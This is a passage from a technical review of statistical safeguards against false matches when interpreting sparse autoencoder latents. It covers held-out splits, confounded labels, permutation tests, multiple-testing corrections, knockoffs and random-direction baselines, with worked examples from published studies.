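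As defined, this is a selection score, because the minimum is taken over the latents and the fitted weights together and no examples are set aside for scoring. It also uses the latents' values before the TopK rule sets most of them to zero, so ties do not hold down the scores of rare latents.

The bias from chance matches depends on the number of examples per task, $n$. The best of 16 million unrelated latents should lower the loss by roughly $15/n$. With 1,000 examples, that is 0.015, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing on a balanced task. The probe scores of the GPT-4 dictionaries also improved during training while the number of latents stayed the same, and chance matches cannot explain that improvement. The bias was therefore probably small, but readers cannot check this from the definition.

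In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues report held-out accuracies for 35 tasks from five datasets, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points or less on each. The benchmark is more likely to underrate a dictionary than to overrate it. It chooses latents by difference in average activation, so it can pick one with large, erratic activations over a steadier one that would classify better. The researchers did choose one setting by comparing scores, keeping average pooling over tokens because it was slightly more accurate than maximum pooling. A single two-way choice for the whole benchmark can hardly have raised the accuracies much.

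Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, went further and split the data three ways. On 113 yes-or-no datasets, they compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary ones built on the whole activation vector. They used training examples to choose the latents, again by difference in average activation, validation data to choose the settings, and test sets averaging 1,945 examples to calculate the reported AUROC. They warn that someone who built classifiers from many SAEs and kept the one with the best test score could mistake access to the test set for an advantage of SAEs. In their main comparison, they therefore also used validation data to choose between SAE and ordinary classifiers. This led them to choose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance was slightly lower than when they could choose only ordinary classifiers.

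Test data leaked into one step, because Kantamneni and colleagues had first used average test AUROC to shorten the list of dictionaries. They averaged over all the datasets, so the effect must be small, and it would have favoured the SAEs, which still did worse than the baselines.

### Confounds that survive the split

A held-out test rules out only sampling luck. Matches caused by random alignment or inherited structure persist on new examples, so each needs its own baseline. Confounded labels require examples that separate the concept from the confound.

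One of the 113 datasets labels texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUROC of 0.82 on it that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Their classifiers used only the last token, and the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Training and test examples shared this quirk, so no way of splitting the dataset could have exposed it. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed it by looking at what the latent fires on.

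On another of their datasets, where the task is to recognise headlines from the Obama presidency, a latent for strings of numbers reached 0.782. That is too high to be luck, which would reach only about 0.58 with 131,000 latents and the 1,024 training examples they used where available. Presumably numbers were more common in the headlines of one period or the other.

Wrong labels can also make a good latent score poorly. In CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent seemed to detect bad grammar but had a test AUROC of only 0.76. Many of the sentences where the latent and the label differed did look ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label for a quarter of them.

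Testing a latent on a different kind of example is harder than testing it on held-out examples of the same kind. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but when Kantamneni and colleagues had the prompts translated into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The original score was correct, but the latent detects a narrower concept than its label suggests.

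Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tried this with a more abstract concept, whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages, to search a Gemma 2 dictionary of 131,000 latents. The best latents classified about 80% of SQuAD questions correctly. Rewording the prompt in five ways made little difference to accuracy, but changing the kind of question did. In the later of the two layers they studied, several of the latents did well on equations that may contain an undefined variable, and a few did well on questions about the age of a person who may or may not be famous. Accuracy was poor on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions.

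When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent with more than 80% accuracy on every one, while luck would give about 60% on the smallest. But several of these were not the latents that the SQuAD search had picked. They conclude that the standard search can fail even where good latents exist. Their results also fit the possibility that the dictionary has no latent for answerability, only separate ones for undefined variables, unfamiliar names and so on. Classifiers trained on the whole activation vector also transferred unevenly, so the SAE may not be the main cause of the problem. In either case, the SQuAD score mainly supports a claim about SQuAD-like questions.

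The usual remedy for a suspected confound is to use matched negatives, which are negative examples that share as much as possible with the positives apart from the concept. For the nurse latent, this would mean comparing female nurses with women in other professions and male nurses with men in other professions, using biographies of similar length from the same website. A latent that scored well because it tracked gender would drop to 0.5. Including doctors among the negatives would also reveal a latent that only detects hospital vocabulary.

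Different kinds of negative examples reveal different confounds, and Baker uses two. *ESSI* ranks latents by comparing patches of the object with patches of other objects, so a latent that responds to any foreground object gains no advantage. Its classifiers then compare patches inside and outside the object within the same picture, so the prompt, style and background are the same for both.

### Thirteen candidates in a neutrino model

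*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, from August 2026, combines most of these precautions. The model, PolarBERT, estimates where a neutrino came from using the pulses of light it leaves in the IceCube detector under the Antarctic ice. It summarises each event in 256 numbers, and the physicists trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on those summaries. They looked for latents that detect "clean" events, in which almost no pulses are flagged for incomplete readout, and "auxiliary-dominated" events, in which nearly all are.

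One study divided a million simulated events into five non-overlapping sets. The first 75% were used to train the dictionary and 10% to check its reconstructions. Another 7% were used to rank the latents by AUROC, 6% to rescore the candidates without reselecting, and the last 2% to test the effect of removing a latent. The thresholds for each stage were fixed before the held-out evaluation.

The best latent for clean events, number 640, scored 0.913 on the ranking set and 0.911 on new events. The best for auxiliary-dominated events scored 0.832 and 0.840. Sampling luck posed little risk because there were only 1,024 latents to choose from and about 70,000 events to rank them on. The candidates failed a different test, in which the physicists compared positive and negative events with similar pulse counts, total brightness and direction.

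Of the 13 leading candidates, three passed as matches. One of these was a second latent for clean events, which scored below the threshold of 0.75 but kept its score after matching. The physicists rejected nine others. One of the nine had a score that fell from 0.63 to 0.55 on matched events. Another looked impressive at first because clean events were 15 times as common among its strongest activations as in the whole sample, but it fired on only 1.4% of events, and its AUROC after matching was 0.51. The physicists kept the remaining candidate, number 973, for study but did not call it a match. It fired on 41% of events and its activation rose with brightness on average, but it could not reliably tell bright events from dim ones.

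Cleanliness and brightness are correlated in these data, so the physicists also compared bright and dim events within the clean class. Latent 640 distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.82, so they named it "bright-clean". They could not match auxiliary-dominated and clean events on the number of ordinary pulses, because that number nearly determines the class. This left no usable pairs, so no choice of negatives could separate the effect of pulse count from that of class.

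They then repeated the search in three more dictionaries with different random starting points. A bright-clean latent appeared in all four dictionaries and passed every control in three of the four. The auxiliary latent passed every control only in the original dictionary.

In the last stage, the physicists set a latent to zero and measured the change in the model's output. They compared this with the effect of removing 20 other latents that fire about as often, because removing a frequent latent disturbs many events regardless of what it represents. Removing latent 640 increased the error in the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the controls and 56 degrees when they replaced the whole summary with its average. None of the three matches had a measurable effect on the direction, but removing latent 973 added between 11 and 15 degrees to the error for clean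 events.

The physicists also trained a second output on the same summaries to predict the size of the direction error. This output did rely on latent 640. Removing the latent raised the predicted error (measured as the error plus one degree, because of the logarithmic scale) by about 36%, far more than the controls did, and the effect recurred in all four dictionaries. The auxiliary latent had a smaller effect, large enough to count in only one of the three dictionaries that had such a latent. So a latent can pass every test of prediction and still matter to one of a model's outputs but not another.

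### From prediction to removal

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured this gap in four language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. The target was the log-probability the model gives the right answer, rather than a concept label. Six rules each chose up to ten latents per task. Four used the activations and outputs on four fifths of the prompts. Another, FDFI, used a separate selection set. The last used gradients on the same four fifths to predict how much removing the latents would change the answer, a quantity Guo and colleagues call attribution. The researchers then removed each chosen set on the remaining prompts and rotated the folds.

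| Rule | What it ranks latents by | How much larger the effect of attribution-chosen sets was | Cases where it was larger, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Correlation of average activation with the answer's log-probability | 0.95 | 28 |
| Rank test | Difference in rank between the prompts with the highest and lowest thirds of log-probability | 0.93 | 28 |
| Class-mean difference | Difference in average activation between those thirds | 0.72 | 24 |
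| Probe coefficient | Slope of a linear fit at the last token | 1.06 | 28 |
| FDFI | An importance score that allows for dependence between latents | 0.49 | 23 |

On Gemma-2-9B, removing the sets chosen by attribution shifted the answer's log-probability by an average of 2.17 within-task standard deviations, while removing the sets chosen by probe coefficient shifted it by 0.03. Of the four simple rules, class-mean difference came closest to attribution, which is mildly reassuring because *SAEBench* and Kantamneni and colleagues choose latents in much the same way.

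The comparison somewhat favored attribution, which picks latents by the predicted size of the same effect that the test measures. Guo and colleagues also designed the comparison after seeing their overall results, though before running it, and attribution's advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. But it is hard to explain the size of its advantage over the simpler rules by any of these problems.

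A latent can rise and fall with the answer across prompts even though later layers make little use of it. For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first for the task changed this to 0.353, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Natural prompts show how a model responds only to the activations they produce, and removing a latent can create activations that no natural prompt does. Two models could therefore agree on every natural prompt and still react differently to the removal. Testing on more held-out prompts would not settle whether the model uses a latent, but computing the gradient, or removing the latent and checking the output, gives direct evidence.

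## Shuffled labels and corrections for testing many latents

Brain-imaging researchers test thousands of places in the brain at once, and their standard example of what goes wrong without a correction is a 2009 study by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. They then tested each of 8,064 voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. At p < 0.001, 16 voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone should produce about eight, but 16 is not remarkable, because the software smooths neighbouring voxels together and false positives therefore tend to clump. With either of two standard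 corrections for multiple tests, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

*Go Figure*, a paper on how neuroscientists present brain images, points out that the salmon study's message was only that researchers should correct for the number of tests, though people often cite it as proof that brain scans are unreliable. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues checked five journals for 2008 and found corrections in only 60% to 75% of the relevant papers.

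*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT, an older Google language model, with random weights. Some components of its activations correlate with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at p < 0.05, although the network has learned nothing. These correlations are weak, and a correction should remove them.

### The max-statistic permutation test

The most direct correction is to find out how high the best match scores when the labels mean nothing. Neuroscientists have done this since the 1990s by shuffling labels, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a standard introduction. For a dictionary, the procedure is:

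1. Score every latent against the real labels and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the documents, so that all examples from one document move together.
3. Score every latent against the shuffled labels and keep only the highest score, the null maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ null maxima.
5. Count the null maxima that are at least as high as the real best score. If there are $b$ of them, then

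$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

If 20 of 999 shuffles produce a best score as high as the real one, p is 21/1,000, or 0.021.

The test uses the maximum score because at least one false positive occurs exactly when the highest-scoring unrelated latent passes the threshold. A threshold that only 5% of null maxima exceed therefore limits the chance of any false match to 5%. The researcher can report every latent above this threshold, not only the highest-scoring one.

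Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the latents keep all their correlations with one another. The formulas for the expected maximum needed assumptions about these correlations, but, as Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) notes, the permutation version doesn't require independent tests. It also corrects for the rest of the search, provided that each shuffle repeats it, so a researcher who tried ten cut-offs in 26 layers has to try them all again on each set of shuffled labels.

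The added 1 in the formula counts the real labelling, which is one of the possible arrangements. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that without it, some tests get a p-value of exactly zero by chance, and no later correction can remove these zeros. If researchers compute a separate p-value for each of 30,000 genes using 1,000 shuffles, about 30 genes get a zero even if no gene matters. With the same number of shuffles, a dictionary of a million unrelated latents would produce about a thousand zeros.

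A single threshold for the whole dictionary suits some latents better than others. Suppose a dictionary is tested on 50 positive and 50 negative documents, and 10,000 of its latents fire often enough that their AUROCs under shuffling roughly follow a normal curve, while the rest fire rarely. The frequent latents determine the null maximum, and about 8% of shuffles produce a best AUROC of at least 0.75. A latent that fires on 25 of the positives and none of the negatives has an AUROC of exactly 0.75, so it fails at the 5% level. Yet the chance that all 25 firings would be on positives is only about 5 in 10 billion, which is convincing even among a million latents. Dividing each latent's distance from 0.5 by its own standard error under shuffling, before taking the maximum, corrects this. The latent in the example is then 5.7 standard errors above chance. The problem is worse for raw differences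 in activation, where the latents with the largest activations set the threshold for all the others.

### Choosing what to shuffle

Shuffling the labels of individual tokens gives the wrong answer when tokens come in documents. In the earlier example with 10,000 tokens from 200 documents, the best of a million unrelated latents should reach an AUROC of 0.59. Shuffling token by token breaks up the documents and gives null maxima of about 0.53, so almost any best-matching latent would look significant. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, which sets out the rules for brain imaging, requires blocks of equal size when whole blocks are swapped. Averaging each document into a single row is the easy way to meet this condition.

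The number of documents limits how small p can get. With three positive and three negative documents, the labels can be assigned in only 20 ways, so p cannot fall below 0.05 however many tokens the documents contain.

Shuffling labels within groups can deal with a known confound. In a hypothetical set of biographies, 45 of 50 nurses and 5 of 50 other people are women. If the researcher shuffles the profession labels separately among women and men, every shuffled set of "nurses" still contains 45 women. A latent that fires exactly on women then has an AUROC of 0.90 in every shuffle, the same as with the real labels, so its p-value is 1. But those scores of 0.90 would also hide a weaker latent that tracks profession, so the search should also use negatives matched by gender. The test cannot help with the *SAEBench* set of female nurses and male professors, because shuffling within gender leaves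 every label unchanged.

Interpretability researchers used random labels before SAEs became common. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether a probe that predicts parts of speech reads them from the model's activations or memorises words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If a probe does almost as well on the random tags, its selectivity is low, and its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about the model.

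Each word keeps its random tag, so a probe can learn the tags and predict them on new text, which is impossible after an ordinary shuffle. The same idea applies to latents whose concept depends on one or two words. To judge a latent for "nurse", a researcher could find the best latent for each of a few hundred random words of similar frequency. If most of these latents have an AUROC near 0.95, the same score for "nurse" shows mainly that the dictionary has latents for common words.

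### The cost with millions of latents

The language model and the SAE have to run only once for a thousand shuffles of the labels. The remaining computation depends on the match score. AUROC depends only on the sum of the positive examples' ranks, so the researcher can rank the examples once per latent and add up a different selection of ranks for each shuffle. For 16.8 million latents, 1,000 documents and 1,000 shuffles, that makes about 17 trillion additions. A current data-centre GPU can do them as one large matrix multiplication in seconds, although the table of ranks takes up 34 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. F1 needs only counts, so it also takes little compute. Scores that require fitting a model take much more. The probe loss in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fits a classifier to each latent, so a thousand shuffles would take about 17 billion fits for a dictionary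 this size.

Often a researcher needs far fewer than a thousand shuffles. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, the test is valid for any $B$, and 20 shuffles are enough for a p-value of 0.048. With so few shuffles, though, a borderline result may change when someone repeats the test with new ones. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016), in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, compared several shortcuts, including stopping as soon as a fixed number of shuffles, say ten, have scored higher than the real match. A worthless match reaches that number within a few dozen shuffles, which leaves most of the computing time for matches that might be real. For p-values that correct for many tests, they recommend running a modest number of shuffles and fitting a smooth curve (a generalised Pareto distribution) to the upper tail of the null maxima. The fitted curve can give p-values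 smaller than $1/(B+1)$, though these depend on how well it fits.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The two best-known corrections both start from a p-value for each latent. Bonferroni's rule divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 16.8 million latents and a 5% chance of any false match, each latent needs a p-value below $0.05/16.8\text{ million} \approx 3\times10^{-9}$. This means scoring about 5.8 standard errors above chance, compared with 1.6 for a single test. With 50 examples of each kind, that requires an AUROC of about 0.84, and with 500 of each, about 0.61.

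Bonferroni's rule is valid however the tests are correlated. Bennett and colleagues call it too conservative for brain scans, because neighbouring voxels carry much the same signal. Overlap between latents usually matters less in a very wide dictionary. If the latents came in groups of ten near-copies, the right threshold would fall only from 5.8 to 5.4 standard errors.

The harder problem is getting accurate p-values so far out in the tail. The normal approximation is inaccurate there for latents that rarely fire. Estimating the p-values by shuffling would take at least 336 million shuffles, since fewer could not produce a p-value as small as $3\times10^{-9}$. If the score depends only on whether a latent fires, counting arrangements gives the exact probability, as for the latent with 25 firings. Otherwise the max-statistic test is the better choice, because it needs no individual p-values.

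The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among those the researcher accepts. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the target rate. The researcher then accepts the first $k$ latents. If many latents are related to the concept, $k$ is large and the threshold becomes easier to pass:

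| Rule, for 16.8 million latents | What it limits to 5% | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | The chance of a false match for each latent | 1.6 |
| Bonferroni | The chance of any false match | 5.8 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 1,000 accepted | The expected share of false matches | 4.5 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 100,000 accepted | The expected share of false matches | 3.4 |

With no correction, about 840,000 unrelated latents would pass. When no latent is related to the concept, every accepted match is false, so Benjamini-Hochberg also limits the chance of accepting any match to 5%. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows for any correlation, but it makes the p-value thresholds about 17 times stricter for a dictionary this wide.

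The right correction depends on the claim. "This dictionary has a latent for nurses" is a claim about a single best match, so it requires a limit on the chance of any false match. Someone who wants a list of latents related to sentiment, perhaps to study as a group, can tolerate a few wrong entries and will miss fewer real ones with Benjamini-Hochberg, which limits the expected share of false entries in the list as a whole. With a 5% limit, a list of 1,000 latents may contain 50 false ones, more likely near the threshold than at the top. If a researcher picks the most intriguing latent from the list and writes a paper about it, the 5% limit no longer applies to that latent.

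Testing on held-out data makes the correction much smaller. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) look for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. They train a small dictionary on text embeddings and use the training texts to choose 20 latents that predict the outcome. A language model describes each latent, and a cheaper model marks which of the held-out texts fit each description. They then test all 20 descriptions in one regression on the held-out texts. Because the search through the dictionary used different texts, they have to correct for only 20 tests, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, or about three standard errors.

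Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, 45 of 60 descriptions passed, compared with at most 24 for any of three rival methods. If all 60 had been unrelated to the outcomes, the expected number to pass would have been 0.15. A description could pass with only a weak relationship to the outcome. One headline description that passed, "mentions photography, images, or visual representations", had an AUROC of only 0.51 by itself.

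### Knockoffs

A permutation test checks for any relationship between a latent and the labels. Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues described in 2018, test the stricter condition that the latent adds information about the labels beyond what the other latents supply. The method creates an artificial counterpart for each latent and counts how often the latents score higher than their counterparts.

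Enkhbayar applied it to the 32,768 latents and 4,096 film-review sentences mentioned earlier. The dictionary belongs to Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and the sentences come from SST-2, which labels each one positive or negative. The steps were:

1. Keep the 512 latents with the highest average activation.
2. Make an artificial copy of each, called its knockoff. The copies should have the same correlations with one another, and with the other latents, as the originals have. The recipe for making them never uses the labels.
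3. Fit one logistic regression to all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero.
4. Subtract the size of each copy's coefficient from the size of the original's: $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.
5. Select every latent with $W_j \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

An unrelated latent should lose to its copy as often as it wins, so the number of latents that lose by at least $\tau$ estimates how many unrelated latents win by that much. With a target false discovery rate $q$ of 0.1, Enkhbayar got a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents lost by that margin. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the highly active latents encode sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

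The 10% guarantee depends on how good the copies are. Enkhbayar made each copy as a weighted mix of the 512 latents plus random noise, which works exactly if the latents follow a joint normal distribution. SAE activations don't, because they are never negative and usually zero. The latent with the third-highest $W$, for example, is zero on 95% of sentences, while its copy is almost never zero and is often negative. An unrelated latent is therefore not guaranteed to beat its copy exactly half the time, and the error could go in either direction. Enkhbayar says in the introduction that the guarantee doesn't require normality, but correctly says in the abstract that it depends on the Gaussian stand-in. The guarantee could be checked by generating artificial labels from a few known latents and counting how many other latents the method selects.

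The filter in the first step doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't bias the test. But it removes 98% of the dictionary and favours frequent latents over rare ones that may be more specific. Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may lose important rare latents. Some such filter is hard to avoid, because the method requires estimating the covariance of every pair of latents, which takes more examples than there are latents. For a million latents, the covariance matrix would have a trillion entries. The method therefore avoids the problem of very wide dictionaries by searching only the latents that pass the filter.

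Enkhbayar also takes the classifier's 77.4% accuracy as evidence that the latents carry real signal, but that accuracy was measured on the sentences used to train the classifier. Enkhbayar attributes the figure to the 129 selected latents in one place and to all 1,024 columns in another, which changes the accuracy to expect from noise. An ordinary linear fit to 1,024 columns of noise would get about 72% of 4,096 random training labels right, though the penalty would lower that somewhat. With 129 columns of noise, it would get 57% right, or more if the columns had been selected using the same sentences.

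The reported 5.4-fold separation between selected and rejected latents is circular. It compares the average $W$ of latents selected for high $W$ with the average size of $W$ among the rest, so the ratio would be well above 1 even for noise.

The weakest part of the argument is treating latents that were not selected as noise. If two latents both track sentiment and fire on nearly the same sentences, neither adds much to the other, and the regression may assign little weight to one or both. Overlap also forces the copies to resemble the originals more closely, which makes it harder for any latent to clearly outperform its copy. And 4,096 sentences may be too few to reveal a weak relationship. Enkhbayar's results suggest that the method missed some related latents, since 332 of the 512 had a positive $W$, 152 more than did not. Unrelated latents should be split equally between the two groups,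 which would put the number of related latents somewhat above the 129 selected, if the copies were good enough for the argument to hold.

Under the method's assumptions, unrelated latents score lower than their copies about half the time, some of them by a wide margin, so a negative value of $W$ needs no special explanation. Enkhbayar, however, interprets the most negative values as a sign that those latents are "actively misleading".

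### Significance without learning

All of these tests can reject the hypothesis that a latent is unrelated to the labels, but in a large labelled set even a very weak relationship can be enough to pass them. A latent with a true AUROC of 0.52 is almost useless as a detector, but with 14,000 examples of each kind its expected score is 5.8 standard errors above chance. It would pass Bonferroni's threshold for 16.8 million latents about half the time.

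With enough examples, a latent whose score comes from random alignment also passes the shuffled-label test. Shuffling breaks the connection between labels and activations for learned and unlearned directions alike, so the null maxima include sampling luck but not random alignment. Adding examples lowers the latent's p-value without making it more likely that the SAE learned the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats false positives that a correction can remove as the easy case. The hard cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a network with random weights.

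## Random directions and dictionaries with frozen random weights

Held-out examples and shuffled labels cannot rule out random alignment. To check whether it could explain a match, a researcher can run the same search over untrained directions and see how well the best one does. A geometric calculation gives a rough answer before the experiment.

### How close a random direction gets to a concept

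Suppose a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between that direction and another is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine of a random direction averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.021 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The share of random directions with a cosine above $t$ shrinks about as fast as $(1-t^2)^{(d-1)/2}$. Among $m$ directions, the expected number above $t$ therefore falls to about one at

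$$t \approx \sqrt{1-m^{-2/(d-1)}}$$

For 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this formula gives 0.10, slightly above the exact expected maximum of 0.09. It is too high because, like $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, it ignores how thin the tail is. Sixteen million directions would raise the best cosine only to 0.12, and reaching 0.8 would take more than $10^{500}$ of them.

To turn a cosine into a match score, imagine that the positive and negative examples form two round clouds of activation vectors, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres a distance $D$ apart. The best direction for telling them apart is the line between the centres. Along a direction with cosine $\rho$ to that line, the centres are only $\rho D$ apart, while the spread is still 1. The AUROC is then

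$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho D}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the centres are five standard deviations apart, the best direction separates the classes almost perfectly, and a direction with a cosine of 0.10 reaches 0.64 without any sampling luck.

Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. A common measure of how many dimensions they effectively fill is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis. If 50 axes have equal variance and the rest have none, the measure is 50. The part of a latent's direction outside those 50 dimensions then has no effect on its activation, so only the angle within them matters. The table gives the best cosine from the formula, followed by the AUROC for classes five standard deviations apart.

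| Random directions | 2,304 effective dimensions | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,728 | 0.10, AUROC 0.64 | 0.21, AUROC 0.77 | 0.61, AUROC 0.98 |
| 1 million | 0.11, AUROC 0.65 | 0.23, AUROC 0.79 | 0.66, AUROC 0.99 |
| 16 million | 0.12, AUROC 0.66 | 0.25, AUROC 0.82 | 0.70, AUROC 0.99 |

The effective dimension matters far more than the width. With 50 effective dimensions, even the narrowest of these dictionaries would contain an excellent detector by chance. The variance of real activations falls off gradually, with no sharp cutoff at dimension 50, so the chance of a match depends on the concept's direction. Many random latents will detect a concept that lies along a high-variance axis, but almost none will detect one along a low-variance axis, because the larger variation along other axes will mask it. Random alignment should therefore favour broad distinctions, such as English against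 French, and do badly on narrow ones, such as whether a knight is on a particular chess square.

Sparsity weakens these matches, just as it weakens sampling luck. The AUROC values in the table assume that a latent gives every example a different activation. With a cosine of 0.10, a latent thresholded to fire on 1% of negatives would fire on 3.4% of positives, for an AUROC of 0.51. With a cosine of 0.61, it would fire on 77% of positives, for an AUROC of 0.88. So random alignment is a serious concern for sparse latents mainly when the effective dimension is low, or when averaging over a whole document turns rare firings into a graded score.

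### Isotropic and covariance-matched directions

Researchers usually draw random directions in one of two ways. Isotropic directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Covariance-matched directions come from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to point where the activations vary most.

The better control depends on how the latent uses the direction. If the latent only reads activations, an isotropic direction can do well, because the part of it that lies along axes where activations vary little does no harm. A covariance-matched direction gives extra weight to the axes that already dominate the input, so it is better at detecting concepts on those axes and worse at detecting others.

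In an intervention, by contrast, we add a vector to the activations and measure how the model's output changes. If activations vary within only 50 of 2,304 dimensions, about 2% of an isotropic random vector's squared length lies in those dimensions. Later layers may hardly respond to the rest, so almost any learned direction will look influential by comparison. Random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance remove this unfair advantage.

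Daniel (2024) measured the difference in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Daniel pushed activations along different directions at about 2 million token positions and recorded how much the next-token predictions changed. An earlier covariance-matched baseline had moved each activation towards a randomly generated one, but this subtracts the original activation, which has a large effect in itself. Daniel instead used the difference between two randomly generated activations as the direction.

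At layer 6, decoder directions from all three types of SAE Daniel tried changed the output more than isotropic directions did. Compared with the covariance-matched baseline, some had larger effects and others smaller ones, depending on the type of SAE and how many latents it kept active. Directions from sparser dictionaries had larger effects, but Daniel notes that this may just be because they lie closer to the main axes of variation.

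Other researchers had found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction disturbed the model much more than an isotropic change of the same size, and had considered this a pathology of SAEs. Using covariance-matched changes of the same size instead largely removed the difference. At layer 6, these changes disturbed the model about as much as the reconstructions did. At other layers, the reconstructions disturbed it somewhat more or somewhat less.

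### Rotated networks and meaningful-looking directions

Comparisons with random directions are older than SAEs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether single units in a vision network are easier to interpret than random combinations of units, which many researchers doubted at the time. They studied the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet they had trained to recognise places. They marked the image regions where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these regions with outlines of about 1,200 labelled concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between its regions and the concept's outlines, divided by their combined area, exceeded 0.04.

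They then applied a random rotation to the layer, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network could still make the same classifications. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. Bau and colleagues conclude that training had aligned the original units with concepts, even though a network can classify well without that alignment. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it rotated.

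The other 20% measures random alignment. Those detectors passed the threshold even though their directions were not learned and there were only 256 of them to search. The comparison is a fair null for the original network because it keeps the number of units the same. A fair null for a dictionary with a million latents would need a million random directions, and more than 20% of the concepts might then match one.

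Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, got a very different result when they let people look for patterns. They took the ten sentences with the highest activation for each of 25 neurons in BERT's last layer and for each of 33 random directions in the same 768-dimensional space. As a control, they drew 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators, who did not know which sets were controls, looked for a property that several sentences in a set shared.

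| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 25 | 80% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 5.1 |

The patterns were real, but the neurons had no more of them than random directions did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the ten most extreme points in any direction often come from the same neighbourhood. The patterns also changed between datasets. Neuron 221's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and descriptions of historical events with their dates in another. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

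Bau and colleagues fixed the list of concepts in advance and scored each unit over a whole image collection. In the other experiment, an annotator could choose any concept they could think of, and it had to fit only ten sentences. A convincing description of a latent's top examples is therefore much weaker evidence than a good match to a label chosen beforehand.

### Three frozen baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues extended the idea from random directions to whole dictionaries. They trained SAEs in the ordinary way and compared them with three restricted versions:

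- Frozen Decoder keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains everything else.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each decoder direction move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its starting direction.
- Frozen Encoder keeps the encoder directions at random values and trains the thresholds and the decoder.

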